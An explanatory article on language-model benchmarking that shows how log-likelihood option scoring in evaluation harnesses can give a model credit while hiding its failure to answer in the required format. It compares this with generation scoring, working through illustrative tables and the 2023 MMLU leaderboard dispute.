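# Why log-likelihood option scoring can hide a model's failure to produce the required output format

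## Answers, output formats and the two ways of scoring a model

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers, which researchers use to measure what a language model can do. Many benchmarks are multiple choice. EleutherAI's *Chat Templates*, a guide from a non-profit AI research lab, gives the example "What is H2O?", with the options A. Hydrogen, B. Water, C. Oxygen and D. Salt. If the prompt also asked for a single letter and nothing else, a model that replied "Sure! The substance is water, so the second option" would have chosen the right answer but failed to give it in the required format.

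Whether the model earns the point depends on the evaluation harness, the software that runs benchmark questions through a model and computes the scores. A harness can have the model write a reply and mark it, in which case the model may lose the point for leaving out the letter. It can also compare the probabilities the model gives to "A", "B", "C" and "D", without having it write a reply, and count the most probable letter as the answer. The same model may get full marks under this second method because it doesn't have to write the letter.

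### Tokens, probabilities and perplexity

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next, and these probabilities add up to 1. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) stress in *Speech and Language Processing* that a chatbot answers questions and follows instructions entirely by predicting tokens.

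For the question about H2O, the probabilities for the first token of the reply might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Next token | Probability | Natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| Sure | 0.55 | −0.60 |
| The | 0.20 | −1.61 |
| B | 0.15 | −1.90 |
| A | 0.04 | −3.22 |
| C | 0.03 | −3.51 |
| D | 0.01 | −4.61 |
| all other tokens together | 0.02 | |

To produce text, software picks one token from this distribution, adds it to the end of the prompt and runs the model again, repeating until the model produces a token that marks the end of the response. Greedy decoding means taking the most probable token at every step. Here it takes "Sure". If the model then gives "!" a probability of 0.80, greedy decoding takes that too, and the reply continues toward the sentence about the second option. The textbook chapter *Large Language Models* notes that greedy decoding is deterministic, so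 the same prompt always yields the same text, which is useful for a benchmark. Greedy decoding also produces generic and repetitive prose, so chat products usually draw tokens at random, favoring the more probable ones.

The probability of a longer text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given everything before it. For "Sure!" that is 0.55 × 0.80 = 0.44. Such products soon become tiny, so software adds up logarithms instead. The sum is the log-likelihood of the text:

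$$\log P(x_1,\dots,x_n \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(x_i \mid \text{prompt}, x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

The two tokens of "Sure!" have log-probabilities of −0.60 and −0.22, which sum to a log-likelihood of −0.82. The one-token text "B" has a log-likelihood of −1.90. Values closer to zero mean a more probable text. Since no probability exceeds 1, an extra token never raises the sum and nearly always lowers it, which puts long texts at a disadvantage against short ones.

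Perplexity corrects for length by averaging over the tokens. Hugging Face's *Perplexity of fixed-length models*, from the company that hosts many openly available models, defines it as the exponential of the average negative log-likelihood per token:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(x_i \mid \text{prompt}, x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right)$$

"Sure!" has an average log-probability of −0.41 and a perplexity of about 1.5, while "B" has a perplexity of about 6.7. A lower perplexity means the model gives the text more probability, and a perplexity of 4 corresponds to a choice among four equally likely tokens at each step. Perplexity depends on how a model splits text into tokens, so comparisons between models with different tokenizers are unreliable.

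### Base models, instruction-tuned models and their prompts

The first stage of training, on very large amounts of text, produces a base model, which continues whatever text it is given. It may not continue a request with an answer. Jurafsky and Martin cite an early GPT model that was asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old and responded with another request, to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old. Instruction tuning trains the model further on instructions paired with suitable responses, after which it usually does what the prompt asks.

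A few-shot prompt puts solved examples before the real question. In *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026) explain that a base model can have trouble inferring the task from a short prompt alone, and compare prompts with no examples to prompts with five. The examples seem to work mainly by showing the task and the output format. According to Jurafsky and Martin, even examples with wrong answers can improve a system. After five examples that each end in "Answer:" and a letter, a bare letter is a natural continuation.

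Instruction-tuned models also come with a chat template, a fixed layout with special markers where the user's and assistant's turns begin. EleutherAI's harness can put a benchmark question in the model's template, and by default it then presents few-shot examples as earlier turns of a conversation. These changes to the prompt alter the next-token probabilities. A table like the one above therefore applies only to one model with one exact prompt, and another wording could make "B" the most probable token.

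### Substance and format

A reader can check separately whether the reply about water gives the right answer, however it is worded, and whether it follows the required format. A bare "B" passes both checks. A bare "C" follows the format but gives the wrong answer, while "Sure! The substance is water, so the second option" gives the right answer in the wrong format.

Some tests measure only format. Jurafsky and Martin reproduce a prompt with a question about whether the moon landing was government propaganda. The response must be one of three exact phrases: "My answer is yes.", "My answer is no." or "My answer is maybe." Any of the three meets the requirement, including the false one. A model's format adherence is the share of its responses that meet the stated format, whether or not the answers are correct. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) uses the term more broadly, to cover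 tone and length as well as structure.

The two properties are separable in this way, but they are not independent. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) asked ten models for replies in JSON (a machine-readable notation for structured data), XML, Markdown or LaTeX. On reasoning problems, all six open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were less accurate on average than when they answered freely. Three newer closed models lost almost no accuracy, or even gained some, when only the prompt imposed the format. A format request can therefore make some models less accurate, so a fall in accuracy after such a request is not always a marking error.

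How much a format failure matters depends on who or what reads the output. A program that expects JSON cannot use a paragraph of prose, even if the answer in it is correct, and Lee and colleagues describe structured output as the default interface between language models and software. In *When Correct Isn't Usable*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) measured how widely accuracy and format compliance can differ. They gave GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, a set of school-level arithmetic problems with a short hand-written prompt that asked for JSON. The model got 95.7% of the answers right, but the parser, the program that reads the JSON, could not read any of the responses because the model had wrapped each one in Markdown code fences, the marks that set off a block of code.

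GPT-4o could leave the fences out. When Galeone and colleagues had another model rewrite the prompt over several rounds of trial and error, an average of 95.2% of GPT-4o's responses were both correct and parseable. Adding a line of code to the parser to strip the fences would presumably also have rescued most of the original responses. Whether a response fails on format depends on the parser, and a slightly more tolerant one can accept a response that another rejects. But people who build on a model often can't change the program that reads its output.

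In a quiz about H2O, by contrast, the format is mostly for the marker's convenience. An answer letter such as B lets a script compare one character with an answer key. Formatting also complicates the marking of arithmetic benchmarks. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a correct 18 may appear as "18", "$18", "18.0" or the end of a sentence, and a rule that recognises only some of these patterns will miss the rest. In *The IOL-AI Challenge*, Sánchez, Berrada and colleagues (2026) tested models on puzzles from the International Linguistics Olympiad. They expected exact matching to underestimate the models, partly because of how the models format their answers, so they combined it with a measure that gives credit for overlapping characters. That measure can overestimate a model, which can earn partial credit by copying words from the puzzle.

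The reply about water did ignore an explicit instruction. If the quiz is meant to measure how much chemistry the model has learned, the marker should disregard this mistake. But it may be the most important result for someone who plans to feed the letter into another program.

### Option scoring and generation scoring

Hugging Face's 2023 post *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* describes two main ways to get information out of a model to evaluate it. The evaluator can read the probabilities the model assigns to predefined choices, or have the model generate text and compare that text with the choices.

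The first way is log-likelihood option scoring, or option scoring for short. According to NVIDIA's *Evaluate LLMs Using Log-Probabilities*, the software appends one candidate answer to the question, runs the model over the combined text, and adds up the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens only. It repeats this for each candidate and treats the one with the highest sum as the model's choice (some harnesses adjust the sum for length first). If the candidates are single letters, one run is enough, because all four probabilities are in the same next-token distribution. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) scores its multiple-choice questions this way, "without generation", by looking at the four option letters and ignoring every other token. In the table above, B has the highest log-probability, at −1.90 against −3.22, −3.51 and −4.61 for the other letters, so the model gets the point.

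Log-likelihood option scoring takes little computation. *From Understanding to Generation* (2025) counts one step per option, against one step for every token of a written answer. The method also suits base models because the model doesn't have to follow any instruction, as NVIDIA's *Log-Probability Evaluation* notes. This seems to be a large part of why the practice took hold. *Look at the Text* (2024) reports that early models such as GPT-3 followed instructions so poorly that evaluators could not interpret their completions, and ranking the options was a sensible way around that.

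In the second way, generation scoring, the harness lets the model write a reply, extracts the final answer and compares it with the key. With greedy decoding and the table above, the reply starts with "Sure!" and goes on to the second option. A rule that accepts only a lone capital letter marks this reply wrong, while a person or a more forgiving rule would accept "water" and mark it right, so the result depends on the extraction step as well as on the model. Generation scoring needs only the model's text, which matters because many companies do not expose their models' probabilities. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026) had to use both methods for this reason, option scoring for open-weight models and written answers for closed ones, so its two groups of scores do not measure quite the same thing.

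The two methods differ in what the harness gets back from the model. In EleutherAI's *Concepts & Architecture*, a multiple-choice task returns log-probabilities for the listed choices, and a generation task returns a string of text. Option scoring therefore doesn't examine any generated text. In the example, "Sure" is more than three times as probable as "B", but it doesn't affect the score because it isn't on the list. Hugging Face illustrated this with a question that called for a letter, where the model's most probable next word was "Zygote". The model still earned the point under option scoring because the right letter was more probable than the other three. It would have earned nothing if the harness had compared its generated text with the key.

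Hugging Face added that "Zygote" was more of an example than a real use case, but mismatches between the two methods do occur in practice. *My Answer is C* (2024) compared first-token probabilities with written answers in instruction-tuned models of the time and found large mismatches between the two.

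## How evaluation harnesses pick the most probable option

EleutherAI's LM Evaluation Harness is a good example for following option scoring step by step, because its documentation includes the scoring code and many papers rely on it. For the earlier question, "What is H2O?", the harness reads the question, the four options and the key from a dataset and puts them into a template. With the lettered template in EleutherAI's *Prompt Formats*, the resulting text, called the context, consists of the question, four lines running from "A. Hydrogen" to "D. Salt", and the word "Answer:".

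The harness then makes one request per option. Each request pairs the context with a continuation, so this question produces four requests with the same context and the continuations A, B, C and D. To score a continuation, the harness feeds in the option's own tokens regardless of what the model would have written, which researchers call teacher forcing. According to EleutherAI's *Concepts & Architecture*, each request returns the sum of the log-probabilities of those tokens and a flag for whether greedy decoding would have produced the same continuation.

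With the probabilities from the earlier example, the second request, for B, returns the highest number. The harness compares that request's position with the answer key and records a 1 because they match. A wrong choice would score 0, and the model's accuracy is the mean of these scores over the whole benchmark.

### Adjusting for length and for common phrases

The options in this example are single letters. Many benchmarks instead score the full text of each answer, and then the log-likelihood's bias toward short texts matters. Harnesses offer several corrections. Write $\ell_i$ for the log-likelihood of option $a_i$ given the context. The raw score is this sum as it stands:

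$$s_i^{\text{raw}} = \ell_i$$

The length-normalized scores divide it by the option's length, in tokens, characters or bytes:

$$s_i^{\text{length}} = \frac{\ell_i}{\text{length}(a_i)}$$

The mutual-information score subtracts the log-likelihood that the option has without the question:

$$s_i^{\text{PMI}} = \ell_i - \log P(a_i \mid \text{null})$$

PMI stands for pointwise mutual information. The null context is an empty string, a start-of-text token or a stub such as "Answer:", according to *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024), EleutherAI's paper on the harness. The subtraction measures how much the question raises the probability of an answer, so a stock phrase gets no credit for being likely in any context.

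These rules can each lead to a different answer from the same set of probabilities. The numbers below are invented for the question "Why does ice float on water?"

| Option | Raw sum | Per token | Per character | Log-likelihood without the question | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is cold | **−6.0** | −2.00 | −0.60 | −10.0 | +4.0 |
| Water is made of hydrogen and oxygen | −9.0 | **−1.29** | **−0.25** | −12.0 | +3.0 |
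| It is less dense than liquid water | −9.8 | −1.40 | −0.29 | −20.0 | **+10.2** |

The raw sum favors the shortest option. Dividing by length favors a familiar sentence that doesn't answer the question, and only the mutual-information score picks the right answer. That score does less well on real data. According to an older EleutherAI post, OpenAI used this correction for GPT-3 on only three benchmarks and gave no reason except that it improved the results. The correction also takes more compute, since the software has to run every option a second time without the question.

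The same post explains why the harness does not report per-token scores. Two models that give every text the same probability can still get different per-token scores if they split the text into different numbers of tokens. Dividing by the number of characters or bytes avoids this.

By default, the harness reports two accuracies for a multiple-choice task. EleutherAI's *Scoring & Metrics* explains that "acc" uses the raw sums and "acc_norm" uses the length-adjusted ones. The older post and *Lessons from the Trenches* both describe acc_norm as dividing by bytes, but the source code in *Metrics*, EleutherAI's current documentation, shows that the current version divides by characters. A separate metric, "acc_bytes", divides by bytes.

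The distinction rarely matters in English, where nearly every character takes up one byte. Most Chinese characters take three bytes in UTF-8, the usual text encoding, but if all the options are entirely in such characters, every score shrinks by the same factor and the ranking stays the same. The selected option can change when the options mix scripts, for example if one is in Chinese and another is mostly digits. Confusion between acc and acc_norm is much more common, because both come out of the same run and a paper may report either one as "accuracy".

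### Perplexity in other harnesses

OpenCompass, an evaluation platform from Shanghai AI Laboratory, has an option-scoring mode named "ppl", for perplexity. According to its *FAQ*, the software joins each option to the context, computes the perplexity of each complete sequence, and picks the option whose sequence has the lowest perplexity. This is often the option with the highest log-likelihood, but the two methods can pick different options when the options differ in length.

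Suppose the context has $m$ tokens with an average log-probability of $c$, and option $i$ has $n_i$ tokens with a summed log-probability of $\ell_i$. The lowest perplexity belongs to the sequence with the highest average log-probability, which is

$$\frac{mc + \ell_i}{m + n_i} = c + \frac{\ell_i - n_i c}{m + n_i}$$

If all options have the same number of tokens, only $\ell_i$ varies, and the two rules always agree. That covers answer letters, as long as each letter is a single token. If the lengths differ, the term $-n_i c$ comes into play. Since $c$ is negative, every extra token brings a bonus, and the bonus is larger when the model finds the context hard to predict. Here is an invented case with a context of 20 tokens:

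| Rule | Option X (1 token) | Option Y (4 tokens) | Chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest summed log-likelihood | −1.5 | −2.4 | X |
| Lowest perplexity of the option alone | 4.5 | 1.8 | Y |
| Lowest perplexity of the whole sequence, context averaging −2.0 per token | 7.2 | 5.9 | Y |
| Lowest perplexity of the whole sequence, context averaging −0.2 per token | 1.299 | 1.306 | X |

The last two rows have the same options with the same probabilities. Only the predictability of the prompt differs, and that changes the chosen answer. Perplexity computed on the option alone is a form of per-token normalization, so it always ranks the options in the same order as the per-token score.

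OpenCompass has a second mode, "clp" (conditional log probability), which compares only the tokens for the option labels, as in the H2O example. It needs one run of the model per question, while ppl needs one per option. But OpenCompass rarely uses clp, because a space before or after a letter can change how the tokenizer encodes it and make the results unreliable. The same concern applies to other harnesses. EleutherAI's lettered format, for example, puts a space between "Answer:" and the letter by default, and many tokenizers have separate tokens for "B" with and without a leading space.

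Inspect, the evaluation framework of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), has a scorer called "target_perplexity" that uses only the probabilities of the target tokens that follow the context. UK AISI's guide *Perplexity* likens this to the log-likelihood pattern in EleutherAI's harness. The scorer's built-in metrics report average perplexity, per token or per sequence, but don't choose among options, so an evaluator who wants an accuracy has to score every option and add the comparison. The guide also recommends sending the model raw text without a chat template, since role markers would distort the probabilities.

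Hugging Face's lighteval is closer to EleutherAI's harness. Its main multiple-choice metric counts how often the option with the best log-probability is correct, and its *Metric List* recommends normalizing by length. The library offers normalization by character, by mutual information and by token, the last of which EleutherAI leaves out on principle. "Accuracy by log-likelihood" can thus refer to several calculations, and a score is hard to reproduce without knowing which one the evaluator used.

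### Letters, cloze and hybrid prompts

The evaluator also has to decide what to put in the prompt and which strings to score. Qian and colleagues distinguish three layouts, shown here with the H2O question:

| Layout | Prompt | Strings scored |
|---|---|---|
| Letters | Question: What is H2O? A. Hydrogen B. Water C. Oxygen D. Salt Answer: | A, B, C, D |
| Cloze | Question: What is H2O? Answer: | Hydrogen, Water, Oxygen, Salt |
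| Hybrid | Question: What is H2O? - Hydrogen - Water - Oxygen - Salt Answer: | Hydrogen, Water, Oxygen, Salt |

The letter layout takes the least compute and needs no length correction. But besides knowing that H2O is water, the model has to connect water with the letter B, a skill that researchers call symbol binding. Bunn, Wiegreffe and Bogin (2025), in *Fine-Tune on the Format First*, point out that models acquire this skill only after some training. They also describe label bias, a preference for a letter such as A regardless of the question. One way to check for an effect of order is to score the options once in their original order and once reversed, as *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) did.

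The cloze layout leaves the answer options out of the prompt, so the model doesn't need to match options to letters, and their order cannot affect the scores. Cloze suits questions that resemble ordinary text with a gap at the end. It works badly for an option like "all of the above", which means nothing without the others.

Questions that ask for a comparison are also a problem when the model can't see the other options. In *ARC 'Challenge' Is Not That Challenging*, Borchmann (2025) gives the example of a question that asks which item has the greatest mass. "Puppy" is correct if the other options are a chicken and a lizard, but not if one of them is a horse. Borchmann classed 21% of the questions in ARC Easy and 31% of those in ARC Challenge, two sets of science questions, as hardly answerable without seeing the other options.

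Cloze scores also depend on wording. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering* (2022), Robinson and Wingate object that cloze scoring conflates how likely a text is as an answer with how likely it is as English. A related problem is surface form competition, in which several ways of saying the same thing split the probability. Bunn and colleagues use a sentence about Adam, whose model has overfitted its data. The listed answer is "disheartened", but the model may put much of its probability on "disappointed", which isn't on the list. "Disheartened" can then score lower than a common wrong option such as "bored", and the model is marked wrong even though it gave much of its probability to a word with the right meaning.

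For capable models, the layout can greatly change the score. When Borchmann switched from cloze to letters, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, rose from 64% to 93% on ARC Challenge and from 48% to 89% on OpenBookQA, another science benchmark. Borchmann attributes the gain to the model being able to compare the options in the second layout, and concludes that ARC Challenge had seemed hard mostly because of how people scored it. Several developers appear to have switched layouts between model generations without saying so, which Borchmann inferred by running the models both ways and checking which result matched the published number.

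The hybrid layout puts the options in the prompt but scores their text, so the model can compare them without symbol binding. Evidence is mixed on whether this combines the strengths of the other two layouts, as it should. In *MMLU evaluation setting*, jordane95 asked the maintainers of a Hugging Face dataset about a close variant that scores the letter and the full text together. They replied that they had tried it and were surprised that it generally did worse than either letters or cloze. Qian and colleagues, however, found the hybrid layout the most informative for three larger models in Norwegian, the only language in which they could test it.

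### The 2023 dispute over MMLU scores

In 2023 the choice of strings caused a public argument over scores on MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a benchmark of four-option questions in 57 subjects. Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, ran MMLU with EleutherAI's harness. Users noticed that LLaMA-65B, a Meta model then at the top of the ranking, scored far lower there than in Meta's paper. Hugging Face investigated by running eight models through three implementations of the benchmark.

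All three put five solved examples in the prompt and listed the options with letters, but they differed in what they scored. HELM, Stanford's evaluation harness, had the model generate a letter. The original code, from the benchmark's creators at Berkeley, compared the probabilities of the four letters. The January 2023 version of EleutherAI's harness compared the probabilities of the complete answers, including both letter and text, such as "C. The second pharyngeal arch".

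| Model | HELM: generated letter | Original code: letter probabilities | Harness, January 2023: letter and full answer text |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 0.637 | 0.636 | 0.488 |
| LLaMA-30B | 0.583 | 0.584 | 0.457 |
| Falcon-40B | 0.571 | 0.558 | 0.527 |
| LLaMA-13B | 0.471 | 0.470 | 0.377 |
| LLaMA-7B | 0.339 | 0.351 | 0.342 |
| Falcon-7B | 0.278 | 0.254 | 0.350 |
| RedPajama-INCITE-7B | 0.275 | 0.269 | 0.340 |
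| GPT-NeoX-20B | 0.256 | 0.262 | 0.333 |

LLaMA-65B lost about 15 points in the harness, one of the two option-scoring methods, and Falcon-40B overtook it. The table rules out an inability to write an answer letter as the cause, because LLaMA-65B got its highest score in HELM, the only implementation in which a badly formed answer could lose a point. For all eight models, scores based on generated letters and on letter probabilities were within 2.4 points of each other.

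Even those small differences probably have little to do with format. On an identical prompt, a model can't score higher by generating a letter than by having its letter probabilities compared, because if the right letter is the most probable of all tokens, it is also the most probable of the four letters. Yet five of the eight models scored higher in HELM, presumably because of slight differences in the prompts. The original code, for instance, left out the word "Question:" before each question.

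It is less clear why scoring the full answer text lowered LLaMA's result so much. The log-likelihood of "C. The second pharyngeal arch" is that of the letter plus that of the words after it. A model that copies the words from the prompt should assign them a probability close to 1, but small losses on each token add up over a long option and could outweigh a preference for the right letter. The three weakest models did better with the full text, scoring between 33% and 35%, but were close to the 25% expected from guessing when only the letters counted. This would fit a model that can identify some correct answers by their text but has not learned to connect them to letters.

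Contributors to the harness soon rewrote its MMLU code to match the original, and Hugging Face began rerunning the leaderboard. All eight models in the comparison were base models, and the five examples had shown them what to write. The agreement between generated letters and letter probabilities may not extend to chat models. Mai and Liang (2024), in *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM*, found that Claude 3, a family of chat models from Anthropic, answered the same kind of five-example prompt in complete sentences, so they had to add the instruction "Answer with only a single letter."

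### The case for option scoring on base models

Option scoring can give different numbers for the same model depending on how it is done, but people use it partly because it takes less compute than having the model write out answers. For a question with $n$ options, the letter layout takes one run of the model, cloze takes $n$, and cloze with the mutual-information correction takes $2n$. The saving adds up when a developer tests dozens of versions of a model on dozens of benchmarks.

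Another reason is that the result is easy to repeat. The software draws no random tokens and has no written answer to interpret, which removes one possible source of error. Greedy decoding also avoids randomness, but it produces text from which the answer must still be extracted. Repeated runs of option scoring can still differ slightly. When *Measurement Artifacts* repeated an earlier evaluation of small models, the new cloze choices matched the old ones on at least 99.5% of the questions in two of its benchmarks.

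The strongest argument for option scoring concerns models that can't yet answer in any format. Developers test a model many times during its first stage of training, partly to decide which training data to use. At that point, a harness that required the model to output just "B" might record only zeros. Option scoring ignores format failures, so it can still show whether the right answer is becoming more probable, which is what developers need to know at this stage.

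Bunn and colleagues tested how well this works on OLMo-1B, a small open model with saved checkpoints from throughout its training. On the final checkpoint, they compared letters with the full text of the answers:

| Benchmark | Guessing | Letters, no examples | Letters, three examples | Answer text (cloze) | Letters, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science) | 25.0 | 24.6 | 26.6 | 58.6 | 95.1 |
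| ARC Easy (science) | 25.0 | 24.7 | 24.4 | 46.1 | 57.9 |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 50.0 | 51.6 | 46.9 | 73.4 | 62.4 |
| CopyColors, four options | 25.0 | 31.0 | 22.0 | 97.0 | 100.0 |

The model does no better than guessing when the harness compares option letters, even with three examples. But it scores 97% when the harness compares the text of the options on CopyColors, a synthetic test that isolates the ability to use the multiple-choice format. Letter scoring therefore misses knowledge that the model has. Option scoring doesn't require a model to write its answer, but the prompt can still impose a format requirement that makes the method underrate the model.

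The last column shows results for the remedy that Bunn and colleagues propose. They briefly trained each checkpoint to answer with letters, using 32,000 multiple-choice examples from SciQ and the commonsense benchmark SWAG, then tested it on other benchmarks. On ARC Easy, this was the only method whose scores rose steadily over the ten checkpoints. The 95.1% on SciQ is partly due to training on questions from the same benchmark. Training on SciQ by itself brought ARC Easy to 58.3%, while training on SWAG brought it only to 35.3%, although both sets teach the same letters, so some of the remaining improvement may come from practice with science questions rather than from learning the format.

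Qian and colleagues studied the same problem on a larger scale, using 80 tasks in Norwegian, Finnish, French and Spanish to evaluate 26 two-billion-parameter models that differed only in their training data. In one demonstration, they ranked six Norwegian models with two reasonable-looking setups, both based on option scoring. One used cloze prompts, raw log-likelihoods and accuracy. The other used answer letters, scores normalized by character count, and the probability of the right answer. The setups also differed in how they rescaled and averaged the tasks.

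The resulting rankings were mostly reversed, with a Kendall's tau of −0.6 on a scale from −1 (exactly reversed) to 1 (identical). Of the 15 possible pairs among the six models, 12 were ranked in opposite order by the two setups. The model trained on a web collection called MADLAD-400 came first in one ranking and last in the other, so a developer choosing training data would have drawn opposite conclusions from them. Several settings changed at once, so the example can't show how much of the reversal came from the layout.

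Qian and colleagues compared pairs of setups that differed in only one setting. They judged each setup by whether its scores rose during training, were clearly above chance, and kept the models in a stable order. Cloze won 76% of its comparisons for the small models, and letters won 20%. For three models of seven to nine billion parameters, the gap narrowed to 61% against 38%. This is consistent with the results for OLMo-1B, where the letters carried almost no information, and for Borchmann's much larger models, where they carried more than cloze. Qian and colleagues treat the change with size as suggestive because they tested only three larger models, whose developers used different amounts of training compute.

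They also found a measure that uses more of the information in the probabilities than accuracy does. When the right answer becomes more likely, accuracy doesn't improve until that answer overtakes the others. The average probability of the right answer shows the progress sooner, and this measure won 93% of its comparisons for the small models. A single written answer to each question doesn't provide these probabilities.

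These advantages shrink once a model can follow instructions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes log-likelihood scoring as more common during pretraining and matching the written answer as standard after later training. OpenCompass recommends that base models be tested with the perplexity method on multiple-choice questions and with generation on most other tasks, while chat models be tested with generation on everything. The platform's own paper, *OpenCompass* (2026), describes the same general split. A base model and the chat model built from it may therefore be scored by different methods on the same benchmark, and the difference between their scores then reflects the change of method as well as the extra training.

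## Why option scoring cannot register a format failure

Two models can rank a question's options identically even though only one of them would write an option in its reply. The table shows invented next-token probabilities for two models on the same question. The prompt asks for a single letter, and the right answer is C.

| Next token | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sure | 0.55 | (in the last row) |
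| The | 0.30 | (in the last row) |
| C | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| A | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| D | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| all other tokens together | 0.06 | 0.10 |

With greedy decoding, Model 1 begins its reply with "Sure", and Model 2 writes "C". Option scoring compares only the probabilities of the four letters, and C has the highest in both columns, so both models get the point. C's share of the total probability on the letters is also the same for both models, at 0.556 (0.05 out of 0.09 for Model 1 and 0.50 out of 0.90 for Model 2).

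### Accuracy does not depend on option mass

The totals of 0.09 and 0.90 are the models' option mass, the total probability a model gives to all listed options together, out of everything it could write. If the options have probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_n$, the option mass is

$$M = \sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i$$

Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023) defined this quantity in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* and called it "probability mass on answer choices". They assumed that no option is the beginning of another. Otherwise the sum would count some replies twice and could exceed 1.

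Now let $q_i = p_i / M$ be an option's share of the option mass. Its log-likelihood splits into two parts:

$$\log p_i = \log M + \log q_i$$

The first part is the same for every option of a question, so it can't affect which option is chosen. Accuracy depends only on the chosen option, so it doesn't depend on $M$ either. A format failure that moves probability from the options to other text, without changing their shares, has no effect on the score. This is how a model could get the point in Hugging Face's example while its most probable next word was "Zygote".

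*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) describes the same calculation in stages. It starts from the probability of each choice among all possible continuations, masks out the continuations that aren't choices, rescales the rest to add up to 1, and takes the highest. The rescaling removes the option mass, which is the total probability the model gave to the choices.

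Accuracy can still change when a model's format gets worse. Training that teaches a model to open with "Sure" might also change how it ranks the letters, and then the score would move, in either direction. The change would reflect the new ranking rather than the word "Sure".

Option mass can be extremely small. In *Scoring the Wrong Question*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a prompt that quoted a reading-comprehension question and asked how many of 100 readers would answer it correctly from a short note. The permitted replies were 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. But the quoted question ended with its own instruction to answer A, B, C or D, and some models followed that instruction first. On one item, Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, assigned a probability of almost exactly 1 to the letter A and about 5 × 10⁻¹² to the five numbers combined.

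The scoring software still turned those five tiny probabilities into a forecast. Averaged over three Qwen3 models, the forecasts were no better than chance at separating questions the reader got right from those it got wrong. When Qwen3-4B wrote its reply freely, it put "A" on the first line and "50" on the second. Its forecast was in the permitted form, but it came after the position where the software read the probabilities.

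### Length-adjusted scores

The argument above holds for the raw log-likelihoods behind EleutherAI's "acc" metric. It also holds for answer letters under any length correction, since they all have the same length. But it doesn't hold when the options differ in length and the harness divides each log-likelihood by that length.

Suppose a model becomes more likely to open with "Sure!", and the probability of every option falls by the same factor $k$, which is less than 1. For an option with log-likelihood $\ell_i$ and length $L_i$, the adjusted score becomes

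$$\frac{\ell_i + \log k}{L_i} = \frac{\ell_i}{L_i} - \frac{|\log k|}{L_i}$$

The penalty on the right is smaller for longer options, so a uniform fall in option mass favors them. It can change the chosen answer, as in this invented case:

| Score | Option X (10 characters) | Option Y (30 characters) | Chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood per character | −4.0 / 10 = −0.40 | −13.5 / 30 = −0.45 | X |
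| The same, after both probabilities fall a hundredfold | −8.6 / 10 = −0.86 | −18.1 / 30 = −0.60 | Y |

A format problem can therefore change length-adjusted accuracy, but the change isn't a useful signal, because the score rises if the right answers tend to be the longer options and falls if they tend to be the shorter ones. OpenCompass's perplexity of the whole sequence has a weaker version of the same bias, because the context adds the same number of tokens to every option's length. The mutual-information score doesn't change if the options' probabilities without the question stay the same, because $\log k$ is then a constant added to every option's score.

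### The gap between option-scored and generated accuracy

The two-model example concerns a single question. Over a whole benchmark, we can express the difference between the two methods exactly if both use the same prompt, each label is a single token, and generation scoring grades only the first token from greedy decoding.

Under these conditions, any written answer that earns the point also earns it under option scoring, for the reason given in the discussion of MMLU. Leaving ties aside, the only questions on which the methods disagree are those where the right label beats the other labels but loses to some other token. If there are $N_{\text{lost}}$ of these among $N$ questions, then

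$$\text{option-scored accuracy} - \text{generated accuracy} = \frac{N_{\text{lost}}}{N}$$

The gap is usually smaller than the share of format failures. Here is an invented result for 1,000 questions:

| | A letter is the most probable token | Another token is more probable |
|---|---|---|
| The right letter beats the other letters | 550 | 150 |
| A wrong letter beats the right one | 200 | 100 |

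Option-scored accuracy is 70% and generated accuracy is 55%, a gap of 15 percentage points. But the model fails to start its reply with a letter on 250 of the 1,000 questions, or 25%. The gap leaves out 100 of these failures because option scoring also marks the model wrong on them. A model that guesses among four letters when option-scored, but never writes a letter in its replies, would have a gap of only about 25 points even though every reply fails on format.

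In practice, evaluators often break one of the three conditions. EleutherAI's harness has built-in lettered formats for option scoring and generation, but their prompts differ. The option-scoring prompt ends with "Answer:", while the generation prompt tells the model to end its response with "The best answer is" and a letter. The generated score can therefore be higher than the option score.

The formula also fails if the model reasons before it answers. Option scoring uses the probabilities at the start of the reply, but the model may work out a different answer over the next few hundred tokens. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), an audit of model reliability, notes that first-token probabilities don't measure the probability of the model's final answer line. Both reasoning and an extraction rule that searches the whole reply for an answer can raise generated accuracy well above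 option-scored accuracy.

One label can also correspond to several tokens, such as "C" with and without a leading space. If the harness scores only one version, a model that gives the other more probability appears to fail, although a reader would see the same letter. If the harness adds the versions' probabilities instead, its choice can differ from the generated answer. Suppose each version of C has a probability of 0.22, while B has 0.30 in one version and 0.02 in the other. Option scoring chooses C, with 0.44 against 0.32, but greedy decoding outputs B. If B is right, only the generated answer is marked correct.

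Multi-token options can cause a similar reversal, because greedy decoding doesn't always produce the most probable sequence. An option might start with the most probable token but continue with improbable ones, giving it a lower total log-likelihood than an option that starts with the second most probable token.

### Parts of a reply that option scoring leaves out

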